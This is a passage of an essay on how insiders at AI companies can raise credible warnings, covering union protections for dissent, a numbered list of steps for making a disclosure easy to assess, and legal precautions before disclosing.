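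A union could still bargain for terms that make dissent less risky, such as severance pay, continued vesting, help with visas, and a rule that the company may dismiss people only for good cause. These would protect every member, including people with nothing to report, so on their own they should increase the amount of dissent without making it more informative. The rule on dismissals would also help outsiders, because in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October, an arbitrator would hear the evidence from both sides and reach a finding, which would be more informative than two conflicting statements.

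A union's official position is harder to interpret because it results from a vote and a negotiation. It shows what a majority will support, but not how many members have seen a problem themselves.

### Advice for an insider who wants to be believed

An insider can do much of this without waiting for a new law or policy. Suppose an evaluator believes that managers cut short a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The following steps would make the warning easier to assess:

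1. Separate facts from forecasts. "Managers cut the test from six weeks to one" and "this model could cause a disaster" belong in different paragraphs. Give the forecast a probability and a date.
2. Say how you know each fact. You might have run two of the five experiments and heard about the others from a colleague. Admit what you could not see, such as the meeting where managers approved the release.
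3. State your financial interests. List the shares you hold or gave up, any job offers, and any dispute with the company. Readers will trust you less if they learn about these from someone else.
4. Name an event that someone can check. Give the date of the decision, the job titles of the people who took it, and the kind of document that recorded it.
5. Say what would change your mind. If the log showed that another team had finished the experiments before the release, you would withdraw the claim.
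6. Tell someone who can check before you tell the public, unless the danger is too urgent or you have good reason to distrust them. Keep a record of what you told them and how they replied.
7. Take legal advice before you disclose confidential material, including to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

An insider would take the last of these steps first. A report that is lawful when sent to California's attorney general may breach a contract when sent to a newspaper, and an employee may not know whether they count as "covered". Koivula and Koch advise insiders to write a dated account of events, to avoid using work devices when looking for help, and not to remove or delete files improperly, because that could weaken their legal protection. They also describe Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask experts whether a concern is justified without revealing anything confidential.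 Koch founded the organisation that runs it, so an insider may want to compare it with other sources of help.
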